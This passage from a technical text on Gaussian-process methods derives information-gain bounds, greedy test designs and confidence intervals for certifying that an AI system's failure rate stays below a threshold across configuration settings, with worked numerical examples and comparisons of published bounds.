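A component just below the threshold is not completely unresolved, so a count with a sharp cut-off is crude. The effective dimension adds up the fractions instead. For a particular set of test points with kernel matrix K, its definition is

tr(K(K + λ²I)⁻¹) = Σ κⱼ / (κⱼ + λ²),

where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the κⱼ are the eigenvalues of K. Each eigenvalue far above λ² counts as nearly one dimension, and each eigenvalue far below it as nearly none.

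One test in the running example has an effective dimension of 0.80. Two tests at settings 0.2 apart have 1.53, and two at unrelated settings have 1.60. A hundred tests at a single setting have only 0.998, since they all measure the same number.

Those hundred tests still yield nearly four times as much information as one test. Information gain keeps growing as the evaluator measures one direction more precisely, because an eigenvalue κⱼ contributes ½ log(1 + κⱼ/λ²), which has no upper limit. Effective dimension measures only whether the evaluator has resolved that direction. Janz and colleagues quote an inequality showing that log det(I + K/λ²), which is twice the information gain, is at least the effective dimension and at most the effective dimension times 1 + log(1 + κ/λ²), where κ is the largest eigenvalue. The two quantities can therefore differ by a logarithmic factor, as they do for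 the squared-exponential kernel.

### The upper bound, step by step

The counting argument assumes evenly spread tests, so it is not a proof. The maximum in γₙ is taken over every test plan, including plans that concentrate tests in the few places where some fast pattern is large. Without the joined-edge simplification, nobody has a formula for the patterns that would rule this out. Janz and colleagues avoid using the patterns. They first bound the effective dimension, then derive a bound on the information gain from it.

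A grid over the configuration space with M intervals along each side has (M + 1)^d points. Noise-free readings of f at all these points would determine part of f, so we can split the kernel into k = K_M + R_M, where K_M describes the part the readings determine and R_M describes what remains unknown. K_M has rank at most (M + 1)^d, meaning that it involves no more than that many independent directions. R_M(x, x) is the posterior variance at x after the readings, and we write ε_M² for its largest value (ε_M is unrelated to the margin ε).

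Because the readings are noise-free, ε_M is also the greatest height a function of norm 1 can reach while equalling zero at every grid point, so it limits how high an undetected spike between clean tests can be. For Matérn kernels, results on scattered sampling show that ε_M is at most a constant times M^(−ν). Halving the grid spacing in the running example therefore divides this bound by about 2.8.

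**Counting dimensions.** Next, take any n test points at all. In the directions that belong to K_M, each dimension counts for at most 1, for a total of about M^d. In all other directions only the remainder is left. Since κ/(κ + λ²) is never more than κ/λ², these directions together count for at most the sum of the remainder's variances at the n test points, divided by λ². Each of those variances is at most ε_M². The effective dimension is therefore at most a constant times

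M^d + (n/λ²) ε_M².

This holds wherever the evaluator puts the tests, and even if an adversary chooses the points one by one after seeing earlier results.

**Choosing M.** The grid exists only in the proof, so M can be whatever makes the bound smallest. A finer grid raises the first term and lowers the second. For a Matérn kernel, the bound is M^d + (n/λ²) M^(−2ν). In the running example with 10,000 tests, n/λ² is 40,000. With constants set to one, M = 4 gives 16 + 625 = 641, and M = 16 gives 256 + 10 = 266. The two terms are equal at M = 40,000^(1/5), or about 8.3, where each is 69. In general they balance at M = (n/λ²)^(1/(2ν+d)), and the bound becomes a constant times

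(n/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)).

For the squared-exponential kernel, the proof replaces the grid with polynomials. The formula for this kernel is valid for all complex coordinates, and polynomials approximate such functions extremely accurately. Keeping the polynomials of degree below M in each coordinate gives M^d directions. The remainder satisfies ε_M ≤ exp(−cM log M) for some positive constant c, up to a constant factor. The two parts now add up to a kernel larger than k, but the bound still holds because enlarging a kernel can only raise the effective dimension. The second term becomes negligible once M log M reaches about log(n/λ²), which happens when M is of order log n / log log n. The effective dimension is therefore at most of order (log n / log log n)^d.

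**Integrating.** The last step uses an exact identity. For any eigenvalue κ,

log(1 + κ/λ²) = ∫ κ/(κ + t) · dt/t, with t running from λ² to infinity.

Summing this over all the eigenvalues gives the information gain as half the integral of the effective dimension with respect to log t, where the noise variance t runs from its actual value to infinity.

For a Matérn kernel, the effective dimension falls as a power of the noise level t, so nearly all of the integral comes from noise levels close to λ². The integral is (2ν + d)/d times the effective dimension at λ², so the information gain grows at the same rate as the effective dimension. For the squared-exponential kernel, the effective dimension barely changes when the noise increases tenfold. Each tenfold increase up to about n therefore adds a similar amount to the integral, and the resulting extra factor of log n raises the power of log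 n from d to d + 1.

In the running example, 10,000 evenly spread tests under the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 have an effective dimension of about 310 and yield about 360 units of information. A million tests have an effective dimension of about 1,980 and yield 2,430 units, so the ratio of information to effective dimension stays near 1.2. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the same increase in tests raises the effective dimension only from 37 to 55, while the information rises from 88 to 193 units. For comparison, 10,000 tests at unrelated settings would yield about 8,000 units.

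### Why the rates cannot be improved

Janz and colleagues show that these upper bounds are not far too pessimistic by constructing test plans that yield this much information. If the kernel matrix K is at least λ² in each of m perpendicular directions, the effective dimension is at least m/2 and the information gain is at least (m/2) log 2, so it is enough to find test plans for which m is large.

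For Matérn kernels, the plan is a regular lattice of about n points. Waves with whole-number frequencies are exactly perpendicular on such a lattice, and those with frequencies up to about (n/λ²)^(1/(2ν+d)) are strong enough to qualify. The number of these waves is of order (n/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)), which matches the upper bound. Because the configuration space has edges, the waves are not exactly the kernel's own patterns. The proof therefore uses a second kernel whose weights fall at the same rate but which equals zero beyond a fixed distance. Copies of this second kernel can repeat across space without overlapping inside the configuration space, which makes the wave calculation exact. The original kernel's weights are at least a constant times the second kernel's, so it yields at least as much information up to a constant factor.

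No such replacement exists for the squared-exponential kernel, because a kernel that vanishes at a finite distance cannot have weights that fall so fast. The proof instead uses a closely related kernel and that kernel's own patterns on the cube. Results by Harold Widom from 1964 imply that the m-th weight is roughly exp(−c m^(1/d) log m). The proof draws the test points at random, and a concentration inequality shows that at least one draw keeps the first M patterns nearly perpendicular, with M of order (log n / log log n)^d. The signal along each of these patterns exceeds the noise by a factor of at least about n^(3/4), so each pattern contributes information of order log n. Multiplying M by log n gives a total of the same order as the upper bound.

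Janz and colleagues state the lower bounds for noise variances between 1 and n, whereas pass/fail tests have λ² = 1/4. The difference affects only the constants, since less noise never reduces the information. The rates also hold on any bounded configuration space with an interior, not only on a cube.

Some kernels fall in the wide gap between the two families. If the weights fall as exp(−τ|ξ|^g) at frequency ξ, with τ positive and g between 0 and 1, the information gain grows as (log n)^(d/g + 1). Kernels with g above 1 behave like the squared-exponential kernel, for which g = 2. An evaluator who finds Matérn kernels too rough and the squared-exponential kernel too smooth can therefore use a kernel with g between 0 and 1 and still know the growth rate.

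### How the bounds reached their present form

Every upper bound on γₙ in this line of work is the sum of a term for the strong components and a term for the remaining ones. Historically, most of the effort has gone into bounding the second term.

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bounds in 2009. They replaced the configuration space with a finite grid that grows denser as n increases, then bounded the information using the eigenvalues of the grid's kernel matrix. For the squared-exponential kernel, they obtained a bound of order (log n)^(d+1), which is nearly sharp. For Matérn kernels with ν > 1, their exponent of n was d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), while the sharp exponent is d/(2ν + d). This makes their bound much looser in high dimensions. In 2020, David Janz, David Burt and Javier González reduced the exponent slightly, to d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+2)), by covering the space with small cubes and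 fitting a separate model in each.

Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, reached the exponent d/(2ν + d). They kept the D strongest components and showed that

γₙ ≤ ½ D log(1 + n/(λ²D)) + ½ n δ_D/λ²

when k(x, x) = 1. Here δ_D limits the variance that the discarded components can have at any single setting. To calculate it, they assumed that the patterns φₘ are uniformly bounded, meaning that one number ψ limits the height of all of them everywhere. Then δ_D is ψ² times the sum of the discarded weights. Without the assumption, a pattern with a tiny weight could still have a tall, narrow peak, and a plan that put its tests on such peaks could gain more information than the formula allows.

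Vakili and colleagues wrote that the assumption holds for kernels used in practice, and cited a paper with explicit formulas for the patterns. Janz and colleagues point out that those formulas describe the patterns of a different operator, the Laplacian, on a larger domain. Nobody had verified the assumption for Matérn or squared-exponential kernels on a cube. Smoothness alone does not guarantee it, since mathematicians had already found a smooth kernel whose patterns grow without limit. The assumption holds for the joined-edge square, where every pattern is a wave no higher than √2, but real settings such as temperature do not wrap around.

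*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) avoids the unverified assumption by first proving the bound on a sphere. The patterns there are known explicitly. They are the spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on a circle. Individual harmonics can have tall peaks, but the squares of all the harmonics at a given frequency add up to the same total at every point, so no test plan can exploit the peaks. The paper then extends the bound from the sphere to ordinary bounded regions. This confirms the exponent d/(2ν + d) for ν > 1/2, but with a larger logarithmic factor.

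For the squared-exponential kernel, *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) calculates more precisely how the weights decay on the sphere. They fall faster than exponentially, roughly as m^(−m) for harmonics of degree m. Accounting for this faster decay lowers the bound from (log n)^(d+1) to (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d.

The 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues removed the remaining logarithmic factor for Matérn kernels, covers every ν > 0, and gave the first lower bounds that match the upper bounds. Earlier lower bounds came indirectly from comparing lower and upper bounds on regret. For the squared-exponential kernel, the earlier lower bound was (log n)^(d/2 − 1)/(log log n)², which does not grow with n in two dimensions.

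The table shows how much the corrections change the Matérn bound for ν = 5/2 and a million tests, with all constants set to one. Each cell gives the power of n alone, then the value with the logarithmic factor included.

| Year of bound | Exponent of n | Logarithmic factor | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)) | log n | 1,900; 26,000 | 550,000; 7.6 million |
| 2020 (assumes bounded patterns) | d/(2ν+d) | (log n)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) | 52; 340 | 10,000; 24,000 |
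| 2025 | d/(2ν+d) | (log n)^((4ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | 52; 4,700 | 10,000; 330,000 |
| 2026 | d/(2ν+d) | none | 52; 52 | 10,000; 10,000 |

In two dimensions the exponent fell from 6/11 to 2/7, and in ten dimensions from 0.96 to 0.67. With an exponent of 0.96, a bound on γₙ is hardly better than assuming that the tests are unrelated. The logarithmic factors, which theorists often leave out, also matter. At a million tests in two dimensions, the factor in the 2025 bound is about 90, which is larger than the power of n it multiplies.

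### What the rates leave out

The table sets the constants to one, so its values don't predict the results of a real evaluation. The true constants depend on d, ν and especially the length-scale. In the running example with ν = 5/2 instead of 3/2, a million evenly spread tests yield about 950 units of information, compared with 52 in the table.

A bound in Iwazaki's 2025 paper explains most of the difference. When n is large, the Matérn bound is proportional to the radius of the configuration space raised to the power 2νd/(2ν + d). The kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to length-scale, so shortening the length-scale has the same effect as enlarging the space. For ν = 5/2 and d = 2, reducing the length-scale from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the bound by about 10. Halving the permitted range of every setting cuts the bound to 44% of its value in the running example, and to about 10% for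 ν = 5/2 in ten dimensions.

Ignoring the constants can even put the kernels in the wrong order. At a million tests in two dimensions, the squared-exponential formula with constants set to one gives 380, seven times the Matérn value of 52. In the running example, the squared-exponential kernel actually yields 193, about a fifth of the 950 for ν = 5/2. In ten dimensions the formula gives over 200 million, and it stays above n until n reaches about 10 billion. The squared-exponential rate is better for large enough n, but in high dimensions no evaluator will run that many tests.

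The Matérn rates are also of little use for ten settings with a length-scale of 0.2. That space is five length-scales wide in each direction, so it contains 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells one length-scale across. A million tests would leave most cells empty, so most of the tests could be practically unrelated to one another.

### Computing γₙ for a given list of settings

An evaluator who has fixed a kernel and a finite list of settings can skip the rates and bound γₙ numerically with the greedy rule of Srinivas and colleagues, without running the AI system:

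1. Start with the kernel values k(x, x′) for every pair of settings on the list, and a total of zero.
2. Find the setting a with the largest current variance k(a, a), and add ½ log(1 + k(a, a)/λ²) to the total.
3. Replace every k(x, x′) with k(x, x′) − k(x, a) k(a, x′)/(k(a, a) + λ²).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan contains n tests. The same setting may come up more than once.

The best plan yields at least the greedy plan's final total, Gₙ, since the greedy plan is one of the candidates. It yields at most Gₙ/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58 Gₙ.

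The upper limit follows from diminishing returns, meaning that a test never adds more information when more tests have already been run. Suppose the greedy plan has collected an amount G of information so far. Adding all n tests of the best plan would bring the total to at least γₙ, so at least one of them would add (γₙ − G)/n or more by itself. The greedy rule picks the most informative test available, so its next test adds at least that much. Each step therefore closes at least a fraction 1/n of the remaining gap to γₙ. After n steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)^n times γₙ, which is less than γₙ/e.

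In a small example, the temperature is fixed at 0.5 and there are five settings, with the context window 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% full. The evaluator wants the best three tests under the illustrative kernel. All five variances are 1 at first, so the starting point is arbitrary. If it is 10%, the rule next picks 90% and then 50%, for a total of 2.40 units, the highest possible for three tests. If it is 30%, the rule picks 90% and then 10%, for a total of 2.33 units, which is 97% of the highest total and above the guaranteed 63%.

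With only three tests, the limit of 1.58 Gₙ is useless, because even unrelated tests could yield at most 2.41 units. The tighter limit is the smaller of 1.58 Gₙ and (n/2) log(1 + 1/λ²), which for long plans is 1.58 Gₙ. If the greedy plan for 10,000 tests in the running example yields about 360 units, γₙ is at most about 570, compared with 8,000 from the second formula.

Step 3 updates every pair of settings, so a list of 10,000 settings needs about 100 million updates for each test in the plan. Srinivas and colleagues also give a cheaper limit that uses only the eigenvalues κⱼ of the kernel matrix for the whole list. It imagines that the evaluator could aim each test directly at one of the matrix's eigenvectors. If mⱼ tests go to the j-th eigenvector, the limit is

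γₙ ≤ 0.79 × the largest possible value of Σ log(1 + mⱼκⱼ/λ²), where the mⱼ add up to n.

The factor 0.79 is half of 1.58. After computing the eigenvalues once, the evaluator can find this limit for any number of tests.

Both limits apply only to the settings on the list. Enlarging a configuration space never decreases γₙ, so a value computed on a coarse grid may be too low for the whole square. Refining the grid until the total stops changing is a sensible check, but it doesn't prove that the total is correct for the whole square.

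The greedy total is also a fair estimate of the information a certifier will gain from spread-out tests, but γₙ can be much larger than the information an optimiser gains. Iwazaki compared an optimiser with the greedy rule in a one-dimensional simulation with ν = 5/2 and 200 tests. The optimiser soon concentrated its tests around the maximum, and from about the thirtieth test its information grew about as slowly as if it had tested a single point repeatedly. The greedy rule kept gaining information faster because it kept testing the whole range.

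## How many evaluations suffice when the test points are fixed in advance

The greedy rule that bounds γₙ also works as a test plan for the every-setting claim. Vakili and colleagues call it maximum variance reduction and proved how quickly its errors shrink. They used it to search for the highest point of an unknown function, but an evaluator can use the same tests and the same error bound to certify a failure rate:

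1. Choose a kernel, a norm bound B, a value for λ and a number of tests N.
2. Build a list of N settings, one at a time. Each new entry is the setting where the posterior variance, given the entries so far, is largest.
3. Run the system once for each entry and compute the posterior mean μ_N(x) and standard deviation σ_N(x).
4. Report μ_N(x) plus a fixed multiple of σ_N(x) as the upper limit on f(x). Issue the certificate if this limit is below h at every setting.

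Step 2 uses no results, so the evaluator can finish the list before running the system. This makes the plan a fixed design. The evaluator can also choose any positive λ, because the guarantee below holds whether or not λ² equals the noise variance.

### Why the upper limit holds

The proof has three steps. The first limits the sum of the variances at the tested settings. A test adds ½ log(1 + s/λ²) units of information, where s is the posterior variance at the chosen setting just before the test. Since k(x, x) = 1, s lies between 0 and 1. Over that range the curve log(1 + s/λ²) bends downwards, so it stays above the straight line joining its endpoints. This means that

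s ≤ log(1 + s/λ²) / log(1 + 1/λ²).

Adding up both sides over all N tests gives the variance-sum lemma, which goes back to Srinivas and colleagues:

Σ σₙ₋₁²(xₙ) ≤ 2γ_N / log(1 + 1/λ²), where n runs from 1 to N.

In the earlier example, with three tests at context windows 10%, 90% and 50% full, the variances just before each test were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97. Their sum is 2.97, and the lemma uses the information from those tests to bound it by 2.98. The lemma is this tight only while the variances are close to 1.

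The second step extends the limit to settings without a test. When the evaluator added xₙ to the list, no other setting had a larger variance, and later tests can only reduce variances. The final variance at any setting x is therefore no larger than any of the N terms in the sum, so it is no larger than their average:

σ_N²(x) ≤ 2γ_N / (N log(1 + 1/λ²)).

If γ_N grows more slowly than N, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the uncertainty disappears everywhere at once.

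The third step turns the standard deviation into a limit on the error. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the results, Σ zᵢyᵢ, with weights that depend on x. Each result is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ, so the error f(x) − μ_N(x) has two parts:

- The smoothness error, f(x) − Σ zᵢf(xᵢ), would remain even if every reading were exact. It is at most B σ_N(x), by the earlier split of σ_N²(x) into a smoothness part and a noise part.
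- The noise error, −Σ zᵢeᵢ, comes from the randomness of single runs. The tests are independent, so this sum is sub-Gaussian with constant R√(Σ zᵢ²). The noise part of σ_N²(x) is λ² Σ zᵢ², so the constant is at most Rσ_N(x)/λ.

A sub-Gaussian quantity with constant c exceeds c√(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. At any one setting x, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

f(x) ≤ μ_N(x) + (B + (R/λ)√(2 log(1/δ))) σ_N(x).

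For pass/fail tests, R = 1/2. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) uses the same factor of one half in a related interval for the probability of toxicity in early cancer trials. It also sets the prior mean to 0.5 instead of zero. If an evaluator does the same, the predicted failure rate far from any test returns to 50% instead of zero, but B must then bound the norm of f − 0.5.

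The noise step works only because the weights zᵢ do not depend on the noise. If earlier results influence later test points, the multiplier may have to grow with the square root of γₙ. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove this for one family of kernels in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*.

### From one setting to all settings

The inequality above covers a single setting chosen in advance. To cover G settings at once, the evaluator replaces δ with δ/G, which keeps the chance of an error at any of them at most δ. The bound widens slowly as G grows because δ appears inside a logarithm. With B = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier in front of σ_N(x) is 2.22 for one setting, 3.47 for 10,000 and 3.90 for a million.

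A fine grid then lets the evaluator bound f at the settings between grid points. By the norm bound, f differs between a setting x and its nearest grid point x′ by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). The evaluator adds the largest value of this bound to the upper limit as an allowance. If the grid points are the centres of 100 × 100 equal cells in the unit square, the allowance for ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2 and B = 1 is 0.046, which is large for a failure rate. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells reduces it to 0.0046.

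Vakili and colleagues make the grid finer as N grows, so that f changes by at most 1/√N between a setting and its nearest grid point. The number of grid points then grows as a power of N, but the multiplier grows only like √(log N). A larger B allows f to be steeper and so requires a finer grid. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2025) states that this too adds only a logarithmic term.

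The same trick lets an evaluator check the results before testing ends. An evaluator who schedules ten checks in advance can replace δ with δ/10, which raises the number of tests by about 19% in the worked example below. Without this correction, the guarantee fails if the evaluator stops as soon as the results look good, because N then depends on the noise.

### The number of tests

The half-width is the multiplier times σ_N(x). Writing m for the multiplier and requiring a half-width of at most ε everywhere gives

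N ≥ 2m²γ_N / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ²)).

The right-hand side also contains N, through γ_N, so the answer depends on how fast the information grows. With the rates of Janz and colleagues, the following numbers of tests suffice for small ε, up to constant factors:

- **Matérn:** (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) · (log(1/ε))^(1+d/(2ν))
- **Squared-exponential:** (1/ε)² · (log(1/ε))^(d+2) / (log log(1/ε))^d

Vakili and colleagues used older bounds for γ_N, so their Matérn formula has one extra factor of log(1/ε) and their squared-exponential formula has no division.

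The factor (1/ε)² in both formulas is the usual effect of noisy measurements. Matérn kernels add a factor of (1/ε)^(d/ν) because, to get a narrower interval, the evaluator must also rule out smaller bumps in f, which could be in more places. The next table shows how much the number of tests grows when the evaluator halves ε, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Kernel | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
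| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 64 | 16,384 | 4.2 million |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 10 | 64 | 406 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 7 | 21 | 64 |
| Squared-exponential | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row understates the number of evaluations needed at realistic values of ε. In ten dimensions, log(1/ε) is raised to the power 12, and halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 roughly doubles the whole logarithmic factor.

### A worked example

We use the document assistant's two settings, with ν = 5/2, B = 1, λ = 1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and a grid of 10,000 points. For now, we assume that γ_N is exactly N^(2/7), the Matérn rate with its constant set to one.

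1. The multiplier is 1 + ½√(2 log(10,000/0.05)) = 1 + ½ × 4.94 = 3.47.
2. For a half-width of 0.05, σ_N(x) must be at most 0.05/3.47 = 0.0144, so the variance must be at most 0.000208.
3. The variance is at most 2N^(2/7)/(N log 2), or 2.885 · N^(−5/7). This is small enough when N^(5/7) is at least about 13,900.
4. Raising 13,900 to the power 7/5 gives N ≈ 630,000.

A quick estimate that keeps only the powers of R, B and ε would be (R/ε)²(B/ε)^(d/ν) = 10² × 20^0.8, or about 1,100 tests. The guarantee requires about 575 times as many. Both numbers contain the factor (1/ε)^2.8, so the whole difference comes from the constants. Since N is proportional to the multiplier raised to the power 2.8, even modest constants have a large effect:

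- The factor 2/log 2 in the variance bound multiplies N by 4.4.
- Using the full multiplier for one setting at 95% confidence, 2.22, multiplies it by 37. The quick estimate has only R²B^0.8 = 0.25 in its place.
- Covering 10,000 grid points instead of one multiplies it by 3.5.

The first two are needed for a guarantee at a single setting. Certifying the other 9,999 takes only 3.5 times as many tests, because each test also reduces the uncertainty at neighbouring settings.

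With a half-width of 0.05, the upper limit can be 0.10 above f, because the posterior mean may be 0.05 too high and the limit adds another 0.05. A system whose worst failure rate is 0.05 below h may therefore not get its certificate. To keep the limit within 0.05 of f, the evaluator has to halve the half-width, which takes seven times as many tests, or about 4.4 million.

The number of evaluations required depends on smoothness as much as on the margin. Lowering ν from 5/2 to 3/2, with the constant in γ_N still set to one, raises the number required from 630,000 to 8 million.

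### The choice of λ

The parameter λ controls how closely the posterior mean follows the results. A small λ makes the mean fit the noise, while a large one smooths away real features of f. It affects the guarantee through the multiplier, the logarithm in the variance bound and γ_N. Setting λ² = 1/4, the worst-case noise variance, would raise the number of tests in the example from 630,000 to about 1.5 million.

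The best value depends on B. If λ stays the same while B grows, the smoothness error dominates and the number of tests grows as B^(2+d/ν), or B^2.8 in the example. Iwazaki and Takeno show that making λ² proportional to 1/B² reduces this to B^(d/ν), or B^0.8, up to logarithmic factors. The variance-sum argument is too loose for such small values of λ, so they prove a different bound,

σ_N²(x) ≤ 16λ²γ_N / N,

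which holds once N is at least 6γ_N. It improves on the earlier bound only when λ² is below about 0.04, so it does not help in the example, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to allow for a much rougher failure rate.

### A tighter multiplier

The multiplier counts σ_N(x) twice, once for the smoothness error and once for the noise error. But σ_N²(x) is the sum of a smoothness part and a noise part, so the two errors cannot both reach their limits. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval that bounds the two errors separately. It adds B times the square root of the smoothness part to a noise term that depends only on √(Σ zᵢ²), and it uses a grid only for the noise term.

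In the example, this idea lowers the multiplier from 3.47 to 2.67. The noise term contributes 2.47 and the smoothness term 1, and the worst split of the variance between them gives √(1² + 2.47²) = 2.67. The number of tests falls from 630,000 to about 300,000, with no change to the assumptions or the test plan.

Teutsch and colleagues compared their interval with two earlier ones in simulations with up to 1,000 data points in one to three dimensions. Their interval was narrower than a widely used one from 2013 in every scenario. An interval from 2021 was up to 7.5% narrower than theirs on average when there were few data points, but its multiplier grows with the square root of the number of points, so it soon became wider.

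They also give a version for bounded noise with a known limit on its variance. This could help when failures are rare, because a pass/fail test at a setting with a 1% failure rate has a noise standard deviation of about 0.1, while R = 1/2 allows for 0.5. But the evaluator would need to know beforehand that failures are rare at the tested settings, which is close to what the certificate is supposed to establish.

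### Computing the variance of the actual plan

The figure of 630,000 tests comes from taking γ_N = N^(2/7), with a constant of one. That constant is roughly right for a length-scale of ℓ = 1.2, which is longer than the side of the square. With ℓ = 0.2, 630,000 tests yield about 535 units of information instead of 45, and the general bound requires about 22 million tests.

Once the test points are fixed, the evaluator can compute σ_N(x) at every grid point before running the system, so the general bound is not needed.

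When the tests are spread evenly over the joined-edge square, a component of f with weight wₘ has a remaining variance of wₘ(λ²/N)/(wₘ + λ²/N), which is λ²/N times the fraction of the component that the tests resolve. These fractions add up to the effective dimension, so the posterior variance at every setting is λ²/N times the effective dimension. With ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the effective dimension at N = 2.4 million tests is about 500, so the variance is about 0.000208, as the example requires.

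| Calculation for a half-width of 0.05 at 10,000 grid points | Tests |
|---|---|
| Powers of R, B and ε only | 1,100 |
| General bound, γ_N = N^(2/7) | 630,000 |
| General bound, ℓ = 0.2 | 22 million |
| Computed variance, ℓ = 0.2 | 2.4 million |
| Computed variance and tighter multiplier, ℓ = 0.2 | 1.15 million |

The general bound is about nine times too high for this plan, for two reasons. It uses the average variance over the whole plan instead of the final variance, and that average includes the early tests, when the uncertainty was still large. For a variance that falls as N^(−5/7), the average is 3.5 times the final value. The straight-line inequality in the first step also overstates small variances, by a factor of 1.44 when λ = 1. A real square needs somewhat more tests than the last two rows show, because settings near an edge have neighbours on one side only.

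If we instead test each grid point separately, without a kernel, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.05 at all 10,000 points with 2,441 tests per point, or 24 million in total. The general bound for ℓ = 0.2 requires only slightly fewer, but the computed variance shows that the kernel reduces the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 20.

Separate testing does better if the system never fails. A run of 238 passes at each point limits the failure rate there to 5%, for a total of 2.4 million tests, because the exact calculation, unlike the kernel interval with R = 1/2, accounts for the low noise when failures are rare. The kernel's advantage is clearer on the finer grid of a million points, which the evaluator needs to reduce the allowance between grid points from 0.046 to 0.0046. The kernel plan then takes about 1.7 million tests. Separate testing takes 330 million even if every run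 passes, because each additional point needs its own full run of tests.

Computing the variance can take many operations. Vakili and colleagues note that the number needed to update the model grows as the cube of the number of tests, which would mean about 10¹⁷ operations for 630,000 different settings. Repeating tests at the same settings avoids this, because in the formulas for μ_N and σ_N, r tests at one setting have the same effect as a single test that returns their average with noise variance λ²/r. An evaluator can therefore run 240 tests at each of the 10,000 grid points and work with a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, which takes about 10¹² operations. In the running example, the variance is practically the same as for 2.4 million separate settings, because the grid is much finer than any ripple that so many tests could resolve.

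The evaluator also doesn't have to search for the setting with the largest variance. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, prove that test points drawn at random achieve the optimal error rates. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) explains this result in terms of the largest gap between test points, which limits the posterior variance. Random points leave gaps almost as small as carefully packed ones, so for Matérn kernels the variance falls as N^(−2ν/(2ν+d)) in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. A random list is still a fixed design, since the draws don't depend on the results. If the evaluator draws it from the deployment distribution, the same tests can also support the average claim.

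To check any design, the evaluator computes the smoothness and noise parts of the variance at each grid point, converts them into a half-width, and adds the allowance for the distance between grid points. If the total is too large somewhere, the evaluator adds settings there and computes it again. This requires only computation, so if no plan within the budget reaches the required half-width, the evaluator finds out before running any tests.

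## Choosing test points as results arrive

A fixed list gives as many tests to settings where the document assistant never fails as to settings where its failure rate is close to h. After the first few thousand results, an evaluator can often tell which settings are plainly safe, and would like to run the remaining tests near the threshold. The fixed-design interval no longer applies to such an adaptive design, because each test point depends on earlier results. The evaluator needs either a wider interval or a way to keep the choice of test points separate from the results that support the certificate.

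### How adapting biases the results

Suppose the assistant fails 10% of the time at some setting. The evaluator runs it there ten times, moves on if every run passes, and runs it another 90 times if any run fails. There is a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance that all ten runs pass and the evaluator records a failure rate of zero. Otherwise, the extra runs pull the estimate towards the true rate. Because only the unlucky results get corrected, the average estimate is 6.9% instead of 10%.

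The fixed-design proof treats the weights zᵢ in the noise error −Σ zᵢeᵢ as constants. In this example, each of the first ten results has weight 1/10 if all ten runs pass and 1/100 otherwise, so the weights depend on the noise they multiply. The noise error may then have a nonzero mean, and the sub-Gaussian bound on its size no longer follows. In a kernel model, the problem also affects nearby settings, because an extra test at one setting changes the weights at all of them.

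### The interval for adaptive plans

Hu and Simchi-Levi state the standard interval for adaptive plans, which goes back to work by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan in 2017. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ (B + (R/λ)√(2 log(1/δ) + 2γₙ)) σₙ(x)

at every setting x and after every number of tests n, however the evaluator chooses the points. (Hu and Simchi-Levi define γₙ without the ½, so their formula has γₙ where this one has 2γₙ.)

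A fixed plan determines in advance how the noise combines into the error at x. Under an adaptive plan, that combination could follow any pattern in f that the tests can resolve, so the proof has to bound the noise in all these patterns together, which adds the extra term. If there are D such patterns with equal noise, their combined noise is √D times the noise in one. The formula has 2γₙ in place of D.

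In return, the interval needs no correction for the number of grid points or interim checks. The evaluator can look at the results after every test and stop at any time.

In the earlier worked example (ν = 5/2, B = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_N = N^(2/7)), 630,000 tests give γ_N ≈ 45. The adaptive multiplier is 1 + ½√(5.99 + 90.8) = 5.92, compared with 3.47 for the fixed plan, so the interval is about 1.7 times as wide. Restoring the half-width to 0.05 with the same test plan would take about 5.8 million tests, nine times as many. With a length-scale of 0.2, γ_N is about 535 and the multiplier is 17.4, so the interval is five times as wide as the fixed plan's.

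The difference grows with the number of tests. The multiplier grows as √γₙ, while σₙ shrinks as √(γₙ/n), so the half-width is of order γₙ/√n. For a Matérn kernel this is

n^((d − 2ν)/(2(2ν + d))),

which shrinks only if d is less than 2ν. The next table shows how many times more tests it takes to halve the half-width when ν = 5/2, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Dimension d | Fixed-design interval | Adaptive interval |
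|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 3 | 9 | 256 |
| 4 | 12 | 262,144 |
| 5 | 16 | impossible |
| 6 | 21 | impossible |

With a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, running more tests leaves the guaranteed half-width unchanged in five dimensions and widens it in more than five. With ν = 3/2, the threshold is three dimensions. The predictions may still improve, but the guarantee doesn't reflect this. With the squared-exponential kernel, the guaranteed half-width shrinks once n is large, because γₙ grows more slowly than any power of n.

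### Whether the extra width is necessary

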